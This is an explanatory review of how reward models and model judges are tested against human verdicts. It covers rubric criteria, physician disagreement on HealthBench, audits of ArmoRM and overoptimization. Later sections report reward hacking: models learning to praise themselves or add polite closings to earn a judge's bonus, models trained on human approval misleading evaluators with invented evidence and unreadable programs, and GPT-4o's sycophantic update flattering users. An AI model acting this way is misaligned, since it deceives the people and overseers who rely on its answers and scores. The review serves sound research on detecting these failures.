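A model whose errors differ from people's can be useful even if it agrees poorly with them. In the variance model, one person's rating correlates with true quality at 0.63, and the average of two people's ratings correlates at 0.71. If the second rater is instead a model that is as accurate as a person but has unrelated errors, the average correlates at 0.76. The model adds more than a second person would because its ratings correlate less with the first person's (0.40, compared with 0.60).

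Some studies have found such gains among models. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt counted as only about 2.6 independent judges, but the panel still did better than any one judge alone. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of frontier models had a correlation of just 0.07 with those of small open-weight models.

Goel and colleagues found that one model can also learn from another that knows different things. They trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had specialised in the task. The larger models' average accuracy rose by 7.4 percentage points, to well above that of the smaller models. They improved most on tasks where the two models' errors had been least alike. They also correctly answered 42% of the test questions that the smaller model got right but a version of the larger model trained on the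 true answers got wrong, so some of their knowledge probably came from the smaller model.

These gains concern errors that differ between models and don't show that models avoid human raters' biases. A model that checks a dose against what it learned from medical texts might catch a confidently stated mistake that most raters miss, while a model trained on those raters' preferences might reward it. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure judges' accuracy and find their shared errors. To compare judges with human ratings, the trusted verdicts would have to come from an outside standard.

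## Reward scores tested against human verdicts on new answers

Developers can test a trained reward model by measuring its pairwise accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred in a pair of new answers. How good 80% accuracy is depends on how often two people would agree on the same pairs, which most of the studies below don't report.

### Criteria and weights

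Lu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *From Relevance to Utility*, tested a model judge's scores against human verdicts at the technology company Tencent, whose Yuanbao search engine uses a language model to answer questions. They compared sets of documents the language model would use to write its answer, not the answers themselves. For each of 2,000 pairs of sets, a person chose the better set and the judge scored both.

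Language models wrote the criteria. Three models answered each query using web searches, and a further step turned their answers into general criteria such as price or performance. Another model then used the 15 top-ranked documents to make the criteria specific, for example by requiring the figure for a new chip's speed. Each criterion had a weight, and negative criteria subtracted points for defects. The people who gave the verdicts didn't help write the criteria, but they judged four named qualities, including usefulness and timeliness, so their verdicts weren't purely overall impressions.

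| How the judge scored the sets | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Full rule | 79.3% |
| Equal weights | 79.0% |
| Criteria from one language model instead of three | 77.7% |
| No detailed criteria | 74.3% |
| No negative criteria | 72.8% |
| No criteria at all | 68.7% |

Using equal weights changed the result by about 6 pairs in 2,000, which could easily be chance. Dropping the negative criteria lowered the result by about 130 pairs, and dropping all the criteria lowered it by about 210.

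Weights often matter little, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose a rule has six criteria with weights of 1.0, 1.0, 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3, and each criterion's scores have the same variance. The weighted total correlates with a plain sum at 0.975 if the scores on any two criteria correlate at 0.3, and at 0.92 if the criteria are unrelated. When the totals follow bell curves, the two rules put about 93% and 87% of pairs in the same order, respectively, and most of the other pairs are nearly tied. Leaving out a criterion can do more harm, because the remaining scores may carry no information about that quality.

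An average over 2,000 pairs can still hide cases where one weight decides which answer the rule prefers. In the warfarin example, the rule preferred the dangerous answer unless the bleeding warning was weighted above 1.3. If one pair in 500 depended on a warning like that, getting every such pair wrong would lower agreement by only 0.2 percentage points.

The criteria may also have helped by supplying facts, apart from any benefit of splitting the judgement into parts. Lu and colleagues checked criteria that contained numbers, names or recent events against search results, so the criteria gave the judge information it might not otherwise have had. This check also brought in some evidence from outside the rater pool.

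The paper does not report how often people agreed with each other. It sorts the remaining disagreements into three groups: the judge was clearly wrong on 7% of all pairs, the query was unclear on 4%, and the sets only partly met the need on 10%. People might well have disagreed with each other about many pairs in the last two groups, so the judge's 79.3% agreement may be closer than it looks to the rate at which people agree with each other.

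### Good and poor criteria

In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) tested whether poor criteria can mislead a judge, even if good ones help. They used two small judges trained to choose between answers, and took pairs of answers from the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style. For each pair, the language model each judge was trained from wrote five sets of criteria, and GPT-5 graded the sets. They then compared results on 300 pairs that had at least one good set and one poor set.

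| Criteria given to the judge | Accuracy, Tulu 3 judge | Accuracy, Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| A random set | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| A good set | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| A poor set | 39.6% | 49.3% |

Poor criteria lowered accuracy by about 11 points in both judges, so the judges were using the criteria. But the comparison is partly circular, because GPT-5 graded each set of criteria partly on how well it separated the preferred answer from the rejected one, and a judge that follows criteria that do this well will tend to pick the preferred answer. The near-zero effect of random sets doesn't have this problem, so it is the better guide to what happens when a model writes its own criteria unchecked.

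Both judges did better with criteria from a larger model than with their own or none. Across four benchmarks, the Tulu 3 judge averaged 55.0% without criteria, 52.8% with its own and 70.4% with criteria from a model four times its size. The Qwen3 judge averaged 74.7%, 75.6% and 78.4%, respectively. In all these tests, models wrote the criteria and the benchmarks supplied the verdicts. The paper doesn't report agreement between humans for either.

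*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared criteria written by models with criteria written by people. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. The 1,147 answer pairs and their human verdicts came from existing preference data sets, collected in separate rating projects. The columns below differ only in the source of the criteria.

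| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human-written criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Each judge was 22 to 28 points more accurate with human-written criteria than with its own. Another judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 75.4% accuracy with only two human-written criteria, picked at random for each request, compared with 58.0% with a full list of its own. All these judges are older than the current frontier models, which may write better criteria.

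In one example, a user asked for Java code to convert every possible SQL database query into the format of another database, which isn't realistic. The human criteria required the answer to say so and to define which queries it would cover. The model's criteria omitted both requirements. They called for particular programming tools and treated "all cases" as a requirement. The judge therefore rejected the answer that stated its limits and accepted one that falsely claimed to be complete.

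Zhang and colleagues don't report how often people agree about these pairs. They also chose the pairs to be hard for models, which is why some judges did worse than guessing. A pair could qualify if its rejected answer was much longer, better formatted or more confident than the preferred one. This favours pairs on which raters resisted an attractive style. Pairs on which raters fell for confident prose could qualify only in another way, such as by having a complicated request. The 80% to 85% agreement is therefore little evidence of how the human-written criteria would do where raters share that bias.

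*Support Vector Rubrics* tested whether criteria learned from preference data can replace human-written ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the judge, accuracy on the same benchmark was 59.0% with the judge's own criteria, 83.1% with the human-written ones and 82.8% with criteria and weights learned from preferences. However, the learned criteria came from HelpSteer3, a later NVIDIA data set that also supplied some of the benchmark's pairs. The researchers removed training examples that overlapped with the benchmark's text, but this doesn't remove tastes that the raters on that project shared. The largest remaining gap was in safety, where learned criteria reached 83.8% and human-written ones 92.5%.

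### HealthBench and its physicians

Medical evaluations more often report how well the experts agree with each other. OpenAI's HealthBench contains health conversations and criteria that physicians wrote and weighted (*Rubricon*, 2026). A model judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion. To check the judge, OpenAI had physicians from the same project make the same decisions for a shared set of 34 criteria.

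*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, macro-F1 against the physicians was 0.709. Among the physicians themselves, it ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the conversation's theme. Macro-F1 is a better measure than plain agreement here because physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. A judge that marked every criterion as met would agree with 77% of the decisions, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.44.

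The judge thus agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas treat the disagreement among physicians as a limit on how well the judge can agree with them. But a judge with less random error than a single physician could exceed that limit, as the trained model did in the variance model.

These figures measure whether a model applies HealthBench's criteria the way physicians do, not whether the list of criteria is complete. They also don't measure whether HealthBench's total scores match overall verdicts, because nobody gave an overall verdict.

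Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, where each case is one criterion applied to one answer. Some physicians were harsher than others, but differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in their decisions. Missing information mattered more, with physicians disagreeing on 28.0% of cases when a prompt lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. When the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4%, about the same as when there was no uncertainty. Clearer prompts would therefore probably raise agreement, but they would not correct mistakes that all physicians make.

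*JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts HealthBench for Japan, shows how such disagreements affect the total score. Two physicians checked each answer against the criteria and agreed on 75.6% of the 911 decisions for which they had seen identical text. Although they used the same criteria and weights, their total scores for an answer differed by 0.235 on average, on a scale where a perfect answer scores 1. The project also tested English-language judges on a small subset of 52 cases that overlapped with HealthBench. Their F1 was 0.667 to 0.674, somewhat below the 0.728 between the physicians.

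In HealthBench, the same group of physicians wrote the criteria and checked the judge. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) separates the roles. Three senior Chinese physicians who had not helped to write the criteria judged 159 answers without seeing each other's decisions, and their majority vote became the standard for the model judge. This guards against writers reading their own intentions into a vague criterion, but the verdicts can still reflect beliefs common to the profession.

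OpenAI has since released a successor built on real conversations between clinicians and chatbots. According to OpenMFM's review, *HealthBench Professional* (2026), at least three physicians adjudicated every example in the new benchmark. Adjudication can correct careless errors, but it also replaces several opinions with one agreed verdict. Users therefore need the original decisions to know how much the physicians differed.

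### Do labelled outputs measure what their labels say?

Some reward models score each quality separately, so a developer can see why an answer scored well if those scores are accurate. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built a well-known example, ArmoRM, in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. It learned its 19 outputs from ratings in eight data sets. HelpSteer's human raters supplied the ratings for five outputs, including helpfulness and verbosity, and GPT-4 supplied those for another five, including honesty and truthfulness. A small network weights each output according to the prompt, so safety can count for more in a question about weapons than in one about algebra.

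Most of the outputs rose with verbosity. Since no weight could be negative, the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity output from each of the others:

adjusted output = output − λ × verbosity

They chose λ separately for each output so that its adjusted scores did not correlate with verbosity in a reference data set. This removes a bias towards length, but it also removes any credit that longer answers deserved for being more complete.

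ArmoRM's combined score matched 89.0% of the verdicts on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for the ordinary reward model on which ArmoRM was built. On RubricBench's harder pairs, it matched only 50.3%. Neither figure is accompanied by a measure of how often human raters agreed with each other, and neither shows whether the separate outputs measure the qualities they are named after.

In 2026, one author published an audit of the separate outputs in a forum post. An output passed if it gave the human-preferred answer the higher score in at least 65% of pairs, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance.

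| Data set | Pairs | Outputs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 800 | 1 of 19 |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 17 of 19 |
| HelpSteer2 | 799 | 18 of 19 |

The 65% threshold in the first result is stricter than beating chance, though the post describes the result as one output beating chance. At least three other outputs, with accuracies of 57% to 61%, also did clearly better than guessing on 800 pairs.

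The output labelled "helpfulness" gave the higher score to the preferred answer in only 43% of the HH-RLHF pairs, which may reflect how the pairs were selected. People chose the more helpful answer in one part of this data set and the less harmful answer in the other. The audit used the first 800 pairs instead of a random sample. If most of them came from the harmlessness part, people would often have rejected an answer because it helped with a harmful request, and even an accurate helpfulness output would then fall below 50%.

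Passing on the other two data sets is also weak evidence that the outputs' labels are right, because an output can predict overall preferences by measuring general quality. When 17 outputs all predict the same verdicts, they may be measuring much the same thing. The outputs for helpfulness and correctness had a rank correlation of 0.94. The human ratings behind them correlated at 0.85 in HelpSteer. A model that learns what the two ratings have in common, without each rater's noise, could easily produce outputs that are even more alike.

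The audit's most useful test was a discriminant check on HelpSteer2 pairs in which human ratings differed by at least two points on one quality and by at most one point on each of the other four. The verbosity output matched the human ratings in 95% of 200 pairs, and the complexity output in 86% of only 35 pairs. The helpfulness, correctness and coherence outputs matched in 65% to 67% of pairs. The verbosity and complexity outputs therefore seem to measure the qualities they are named after. The lower figures for the other three are partly due to how the pairs were selected. Human ratings for helpfulness and correctness nearly always move together, so when only one of them differs, much of the difference may be rating error.

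The post discusses outputs called "engagement", "relevance", "depth" and "harmlessness", but none of these is on ArmoRM's official list, so at least some results must be mislabeled. The five labels shared with HelpSteer2 are on the list, and the 95% for verbosity would be hard to explain if that label were wrong. HelpSteer2 is also less independent of ArmoRM than the post suggests, because NVIDIA collected it as the successor to HelpSteer, with ratings for the same five qualities. After filtering, agreement between HelpSteer2's raters (weighted kappa) was 0.79 for helpfulness and 0.55 for verbosity. The audit doesn't report agreement between raters for the other two data sets.

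#### Information inside the model

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, asked a related question about reward models without labelled outputs. A reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers, then reduces that list to one score. For their benchmark, MRMBench, they froze each model and trained a simple classifier to predict human labels from the list. The labels for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity came from the HelpSteer data set, and those for harmlessness from PKU-SafeRLHF.

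On the easier version, with two possible labels for each quality, the best model in the main results averaged 79.6%. No model did well on all six qualities, but five very different models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity. They may all have learned to always give the most common label. If so, their score doesn't show whether they recognise complex answers.

A successful classifier shows that the model contains the information, but the model may not use it to calculate the reward. It is also uncertain whether the model contains information about correctness at all, because a halo effect in the HelpSteer ratings could let a classifier predict correctness scores from signs of general quality. HelpSteer also has no figure for agreement between human raters.

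### Good rankings within a prompt, bad ones across prompts

Every pairwise test above compares answers to the same prompt or query. A model can do well on these tests even if its scores aren't comparable between prompts. In this invented example, people rated two answers to each of two prompts.

| Answer | Human rating | Reward score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, answer A | 4 | 1.0 |
| Prompt 1, answer B | 3 | 0.5 |
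| Prompt 2, answer A | 2 | 3.0 |
| Prompt 2, answer B | 1 | 2.5 |

The model ranks the answers to each prompt correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 100%. But across all four answers, its scores correlate with the ratings at −0.76, and a developer who kept the two highest-scoring answers would keep the two with the lowest ratings.

This can happen because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so training on pairs doesn't correct a shift that affects every answer to a prompt equally.

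Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested how much this matters by training small reward models on HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings. One version learned both the differences between answers to a prompt and the average rating for each prompt, while another learned only the differences. On 1,123 new prompts, the differences-only version was slightly better at ranking answers to the same prompt, with an accuracy of 76.1% against 75.3%. But when each version was used to select the best 30% of all the answers, the differences-only version's selections had an average rating 0.12 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 4.

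They also altered the scores of six existing reward models, one of which was ArmoRM's helpfulness output. Before the change, the answers these models selected had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection. They then subtracted from each score the model's average score for a separate set of answers to the same prompt. This kept the rankings within each prompt the same but lowered the average rating of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

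These HelpSteer tests again include no measure of agreement between human raters for comparison, but the result doesn't depend on raters. On IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow instructions, the same subtraction lowered the share of selected answers that passed by 6 to 11 percentage points.

A single correlation across many prompts mixes these two abilities. About a quarter of the variance in HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings lies between prompts. If a model reproduced the differences within every prompt perfectly, but half the variance in its scores came from arbitrary shifts between prompts, its overall correlation with the ratings would be only 0.61. That figure would understate the model's usefulness to a developer who wants the best of several answers to one question, but it would reflect a real weakness for one who wants to choose training examples from thousands of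 different questions.

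## Agreement after a model has been trained on the score

The answers tested so far came from people or from models that hadn't yet been trained on the score. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, regardless of why they scored well, so a model can end up writing answers unlike any in the test set. Agreement measured before training may not hold for those answers.

### How good agreement can disappear

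Agreement is weaker among high-scoring answers even if the reward model has learned everything its raters share. In the variance model, the scores of such a reward model correlate with quality at 0.82 across all answers but at only 0.50 among the top-scoring tenth, because answers with similar scores can still differ a lot in quality. The top tenth are still better than average. Two thirds of their extra score reflects real quality, and the rest comes from pool-wide bias.

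The loss is more serious when a rare kind of answer scores far higher than it should. Suppose a model gives four kinds of answer to medical questions, and the reward model scores all but the last correctly.

| Kind of answer | Share before training | Score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 40% | 2 | 2 |
| Adequate | 40% | 5 | 5 |
| Careful and complete | 19% | 8 | 8 |
| Fluent, with invented evidence | 1% | 10 | 1 |

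Score and quality correlate at 0.92. Developers usually train on a score while penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour. The ideal result of such training is

new share ∝ old share × e^(k × score)

where k is larger when the penalty is weaker.

| k | Answers with invented evidence | Average score | Average quality | Correlation of score and quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 1% | 4.4 | 4.3 | 0.92 |
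| 0.5 | 8% | 7.0 | 6.2 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 26% | 8.3 | 6.0 | −0.57 |
| 2 | 74% | 9.5 | 2.8 | −0.99 |

Light training improves the answers, but heavier training makes them worse than they were at the start, even as the average score keeps rising. A test before training would give little warning, because a random sample of 200 answers would contain only about two with invented evidence. The sample would have a 13% chance of containing none, in which case the correlation would be 1.

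### When a correlated score is safe to train on

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) formalise this in *Correlated Proxies*. They call a score an r-correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward on the behaviour of a "base policy", such as the model before training. Reward hacking occurs when a model trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. In one of their examples, a traffic simulator, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes when people drive normally, but self-driving cars trained to raise it learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the highway fast and left other drivers stuck.

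They also prove a lower limit on the true improvement:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [score gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are in standard deviations, which are measured before training. The χ² term measures how much the behaviour has changed. In the medical example, it is the sum of (new share)²/(old share) over the four kinds of answer, minus 1. At k = 0.5, χ² is 1.7 and the formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.67 standard deviations. The actual gain is 0.85. At k = 2, χ² is 54, mostly because invented evidence has become 74 times as common. The formula then allows a loss of up to 0.69, and the actual loss is 0.68.

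A high correlation is therefore more useful when the trained model stays close to the original. But r has to be the correlation between the reward model's score and whatever the developer wants to improve. If the developer estimates r from human ratings, the guarantee is only about human ratings, which include any bias the raters share.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five settings, one of which was training a language model on a learned reward. A larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The language model's true reward was 16.37 before training and fell to 9.16 after training with no penalty for drifting from the original model. It rose to 16.81 with the usual penalty, based on KL divergence, and to 16.94 with one based on χ², which penalizes large changes more heavily. The results for the two penalties were close, given the variation between runs. Both results are for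 the best penalty strength, which would be hard to find without seeing the true reward. The researchers didn't train directly on the larger reward model, because they had found that enough training could exploit it too.

They took the idea of using a large reward model as the truth from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), whose *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* is the classic measurement of this effect. Gao and colleagues had a "gold" reward model label pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on the labels, and then optimised answers against the smaller models. The gold score typically rose and then fell as the smaller model's score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score when choosing the best of n answers closely followed

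gold score = d × (α − βd)

which peaks at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, log d replaced the second d. Larger reward models and more training labels improved the result. A gold model makes thousands of measurements affordable, but it had itself learned from human preferences, so the curve shows how a copy parts from its original and can't reveal what was wrong with the original.

### Essays edited to please a model judge

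In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) compared a model judge's scores with people's as a model rewrote essays to suit the judge. They started with 23 personal essays from college applications. GPT-3.5 acted as both the judge, giving scores and written advice, and the author, revising each essay five times. The judge scored conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style from 1 to 10, and gave an overall score on the same scale.

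The researchers gave the same list and scales to 23 human annotators, who had humanities degrees or taught humanities subjects. Three annotators scored each essay. No annotator saw two versions of an essay from the same series of edits, so nobody could score a version higher just because it was a revision.

The judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar overall scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the annotators' and levelled off, while the annotators' scores fell in the final round. Conventions was the only item on which both sets of scores kept rising. On depth, details and style, the annotators' scores stalled after one revision or fell in the last few. The annotators could see the grammar improving in essays they otherwise thought no better, so they didn't let one impression decide every item.

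The gap between GPT-3.5's scores and the human ones appeared when judge and author could see the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Scores from a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that hadn't seen the editing history stayed close to the human ones, so the model's general preference for certain essays doesn't explain the gap. The researchers suspect that a shared history leads both copies to misread the criteria in the same way.

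With GPT-4 in both roles, the judge still scored the essays higher than people did, but human scores also rose in the later rounds. This suggests more capable models may be less prone to the problem, though the study compared only two models, both now obsolete. Judge and human scores agreed at first and diverged within five rounds of advice, even though the model was never trained during the study.

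### Planting a known bias in a rubric judge

It is harder to see what goes wrong in actual training, because a real judge has many biases at once and nobody knows the true quality of each answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by planting one bias at a time. One model judge scored each answer against a rubric. A second judge looked only for a particular feature and added a bonus when it found it:

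reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The features were certain words, a rigid three-part format, a polite or kind closing phrase, and self-praise, such as a note at the end that the answer meets every requirement. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with each bonus on two sets of tasks, one on following instructions and one from HealthBench, for a total of eight training runs.

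The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the runs, as early as step 68 for polite closings in health answers and as late as step 478 for self-praise in instruction following. Within each set of tasks, it took longest to learn to exploit the features that had been least common in good answers early in training. This is a problem for anyone relying on a check before training, because a bias that tends to accompany good answers lowers agreement the least at that stage. However, the pattern rests on only six runs, and even the most favourable feature was only slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones.

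The damage was clearest on IFBench, where programs check whether answers follow instructions. The table covers the models trained on instruction following.

| Model | IFBench, checked by program | Arena-Hard, compared by a model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Trained without a planted bias | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |
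| Bonus for format | 27.3 | 7.0 |

The model that learned to praise itself did worst on the program's checks and best with the model judge, so a developer who saw only the judge's scores would have chosen the wrong model. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard's judge may give higher scores for some of the habits these models picked up.

#### Finding the shortcut in the training records

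The researchers also built an agent to find when hacking began. It could read the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores from each stage of training, but not the separate bonus. The better of its two versions detected all six cases and was off by an average of 20 steps. Claude Code, a general coding agent, also detected all six, but was off by an average of 33 to 70 steps, depending on the model it ran on. Simpler monitors that examined each stage separately missed three of the six, even when they were given the score.

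The successful agent compared early answers with late ones, guessed at a shortcut and then traced when it had spread. It sometimes found the right moment but named the wrong cause. When the shortcut was polite closings, one version of the agent reported padding with commentary and the other reported growing length. The main test included only runs with hacking, so it can't be used to estimate how often the agent raises false alarms.

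#### How far people had checked the reference judge

The claim that the answers stopped improving depends partly on the rubric judge, which the researchers call clean because it had no planted bias. Two of the researchers used the same rubrics to score answers from 24 randomly chosen training steps. Their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

That error is about as large as the gaps of 0.08 to 0.12 between total and clean scores that the researchers used to mark the start of hacking, but it doesn't affect those gaps. Both scores include the same rubric score, so its errors cancel and only the planted bonus remains. A gap of 0.08 means that 16% of answers earned the bonus, however accurately the judge scored them.

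The error matters more for claims about quality. We can't tell from an average error of 0.095 whether the judge gave overly high scores to answers that used the shortcut, or how well it ranked answers if most of them had similar scores. The human ratings also came from two of the study's authors, a small group with a stake in the results. The program's checks on IFBench are better evidence that the answers got worse.

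### When human ratings rise too

People could see that GPT-3.5's essays had stopped improving, but new human ratings don't help if the raters share the reward model's weakness. In the medical example, raters who also gave 10 to invented evidence would agree perfectly with the reward model at every stage. Their average rating would rise from 4.4 to 9.5 as quality fell to 2.8.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this in two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program solved a problem, and could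 run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether the work they judged came from the model before or after training.

The researchers trained the question-answering model on two rewards, one based on preferences in Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

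| | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong human verdicts, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely improved in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, evaluators would have made fewer mistakes by tossing a coin.

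The evaluators put in as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on questions in both cases and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). But the trained model's false arguments were more consistent and had more convincing invented evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which those programs tended to pass. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

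#### A reward that passed the agreement check

The programming reward would have passed the usual check, because it correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts. The full set of tests, which defined correctness, correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49. A developer choosing between the two rewards by agreement with people would therefore have picked the easy tests over the full set. The variance model predicts this result when a score misses the same errors that raters miss.

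Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models gave more correct answers, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell, so approval alone could make the more accurate model look worse. In the question-answering task, the reward did not depend on the explanations, so the explanations were unconvincing and evaluators often said they were unsure.

#### A replication finds faults in the setup

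In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran the training for the Chatbot Arena version of the question-answering task. At first they reproduced the original result, with the reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. But the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

The cause was in the code, which cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model's input did not include the passage. In those cases, the model couldn't find the answer and the reward model couldn't check it, so training could teach the model little except how to sound right.

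Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage. This required a newer language model that could take more text, and they also had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The missing text was therefore a large part of the problem, though the choice of model or prompt also mattered.

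Wen and colleagues had told the replication team that the limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators often can't check a long source. This is true of many rating jobs, but the original paper didn't mention these limits and presented its training as standard practice. The replication greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training on human preferences produces this behaviour.

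Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, so their work doesn't overturn its finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. No one tested whether people would find the corrected model's remaining mistakes more convincing. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Chandna and colleagues suspect that this and a tight limit on output encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but they didn't retrain that model.

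### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar failure reached the public when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account. The company released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

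The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery, and that the thumbs ratings probably made the flattery worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It calls this an early assessment and has published no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs ratings.

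| Signal | Where the judgements came from | What it indicated before release |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs ratings | ChatGPT users | Part of the training reward |
| A/B test | A small group of ChatGPT users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Offline evaluations | Test sets for maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testers | OpenAI staff who knew its written principles for model behaviour | Some thought the model felt slightly off |
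| Test for flattery | None in the release process | Nothing |

The first two signals came from the same population. In an A/B test, some users get the new model and others keep the old one. OpenAI compared the groups' thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so the test partly repeated the measure used to train the model. If users tend to reward flattery, as several of the experiments with agreeable chatbots found, a flattering model will score well on both signals. Their agreement added little evidence that the update was good for users.

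Some of the offline evaluations had an outside standard, since maths problems have right answers. But a model can solve equations correctly and still tell a user that a terrible plan is brilliant, and none of the standards covered the quality that had changed.

The expert testers came closest to catching the problem. Some worried about the model's tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported flattery in the hands-on tests. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

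Users also helped expose the fault. OpenAI monitored their feedback, along with other signals, in the two days after release, so people in the pool could notice flattery in some circumstances. An answer that earns a thumbs-up on its own may become irritating by the tenth conversation, or look absurd when someone posts it online. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but it won't help with flattery they keep enjoying.

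A direct test could have caught part of the problem before release. Testers could state a false belief, ask the model about it, and count how often the model agrees. Because the testers know the true answer, the result doesn't depend on whether anyone likes the reply. OpenAI said after the rollback that it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process.

### What it costs to check again after training

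Training changes the model's answers, so a developer has to repeat the agreement check on the trained model's answers and compare a sample of them with an outside standard. This comparison is laborious but possible for factual questions and programs. The programming benchmark that Wen and colleagues used has an average of 34 tests per problem, while the evaluators in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple ones. The correct answers to the reading questions came from three to five people working without a time limit.

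A developer also needs about 385 checked answers from each of the two models to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 60% to 50%. At ten minutes an answer, checking them would take nearly 130 hours. Ten minutes wasn't enough for the programmers in Wen and colleagues' study, who accepted almost half of the trained model's faulty programs.

Essays have no answer key, so Pan and colleagues needed roughly 2,800 human scores to evaluate 920 revised essays. Those scores showed that the judge's ratings had drifted from the readers' ratings, but they could not reveal any bias the judge shared with the readers.

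Advice about someone's life is even harder to test. A test with false beliefs doesn't cover a user who asks whether to quit a job or cut off a relative. A developer can wait to see how such decisions turn out, but that takes months, and other things affect the outcome. The alternative is to rely on a few people applying written principles, which is roughly what OpenAI promised after the rollback. It said it would block a release based on such judgements even when the A/B tests looked good. That policy will sometimes delay a good update because a few testers dislike it, and the developer won't be able to tell from users' ratings which updates those were.
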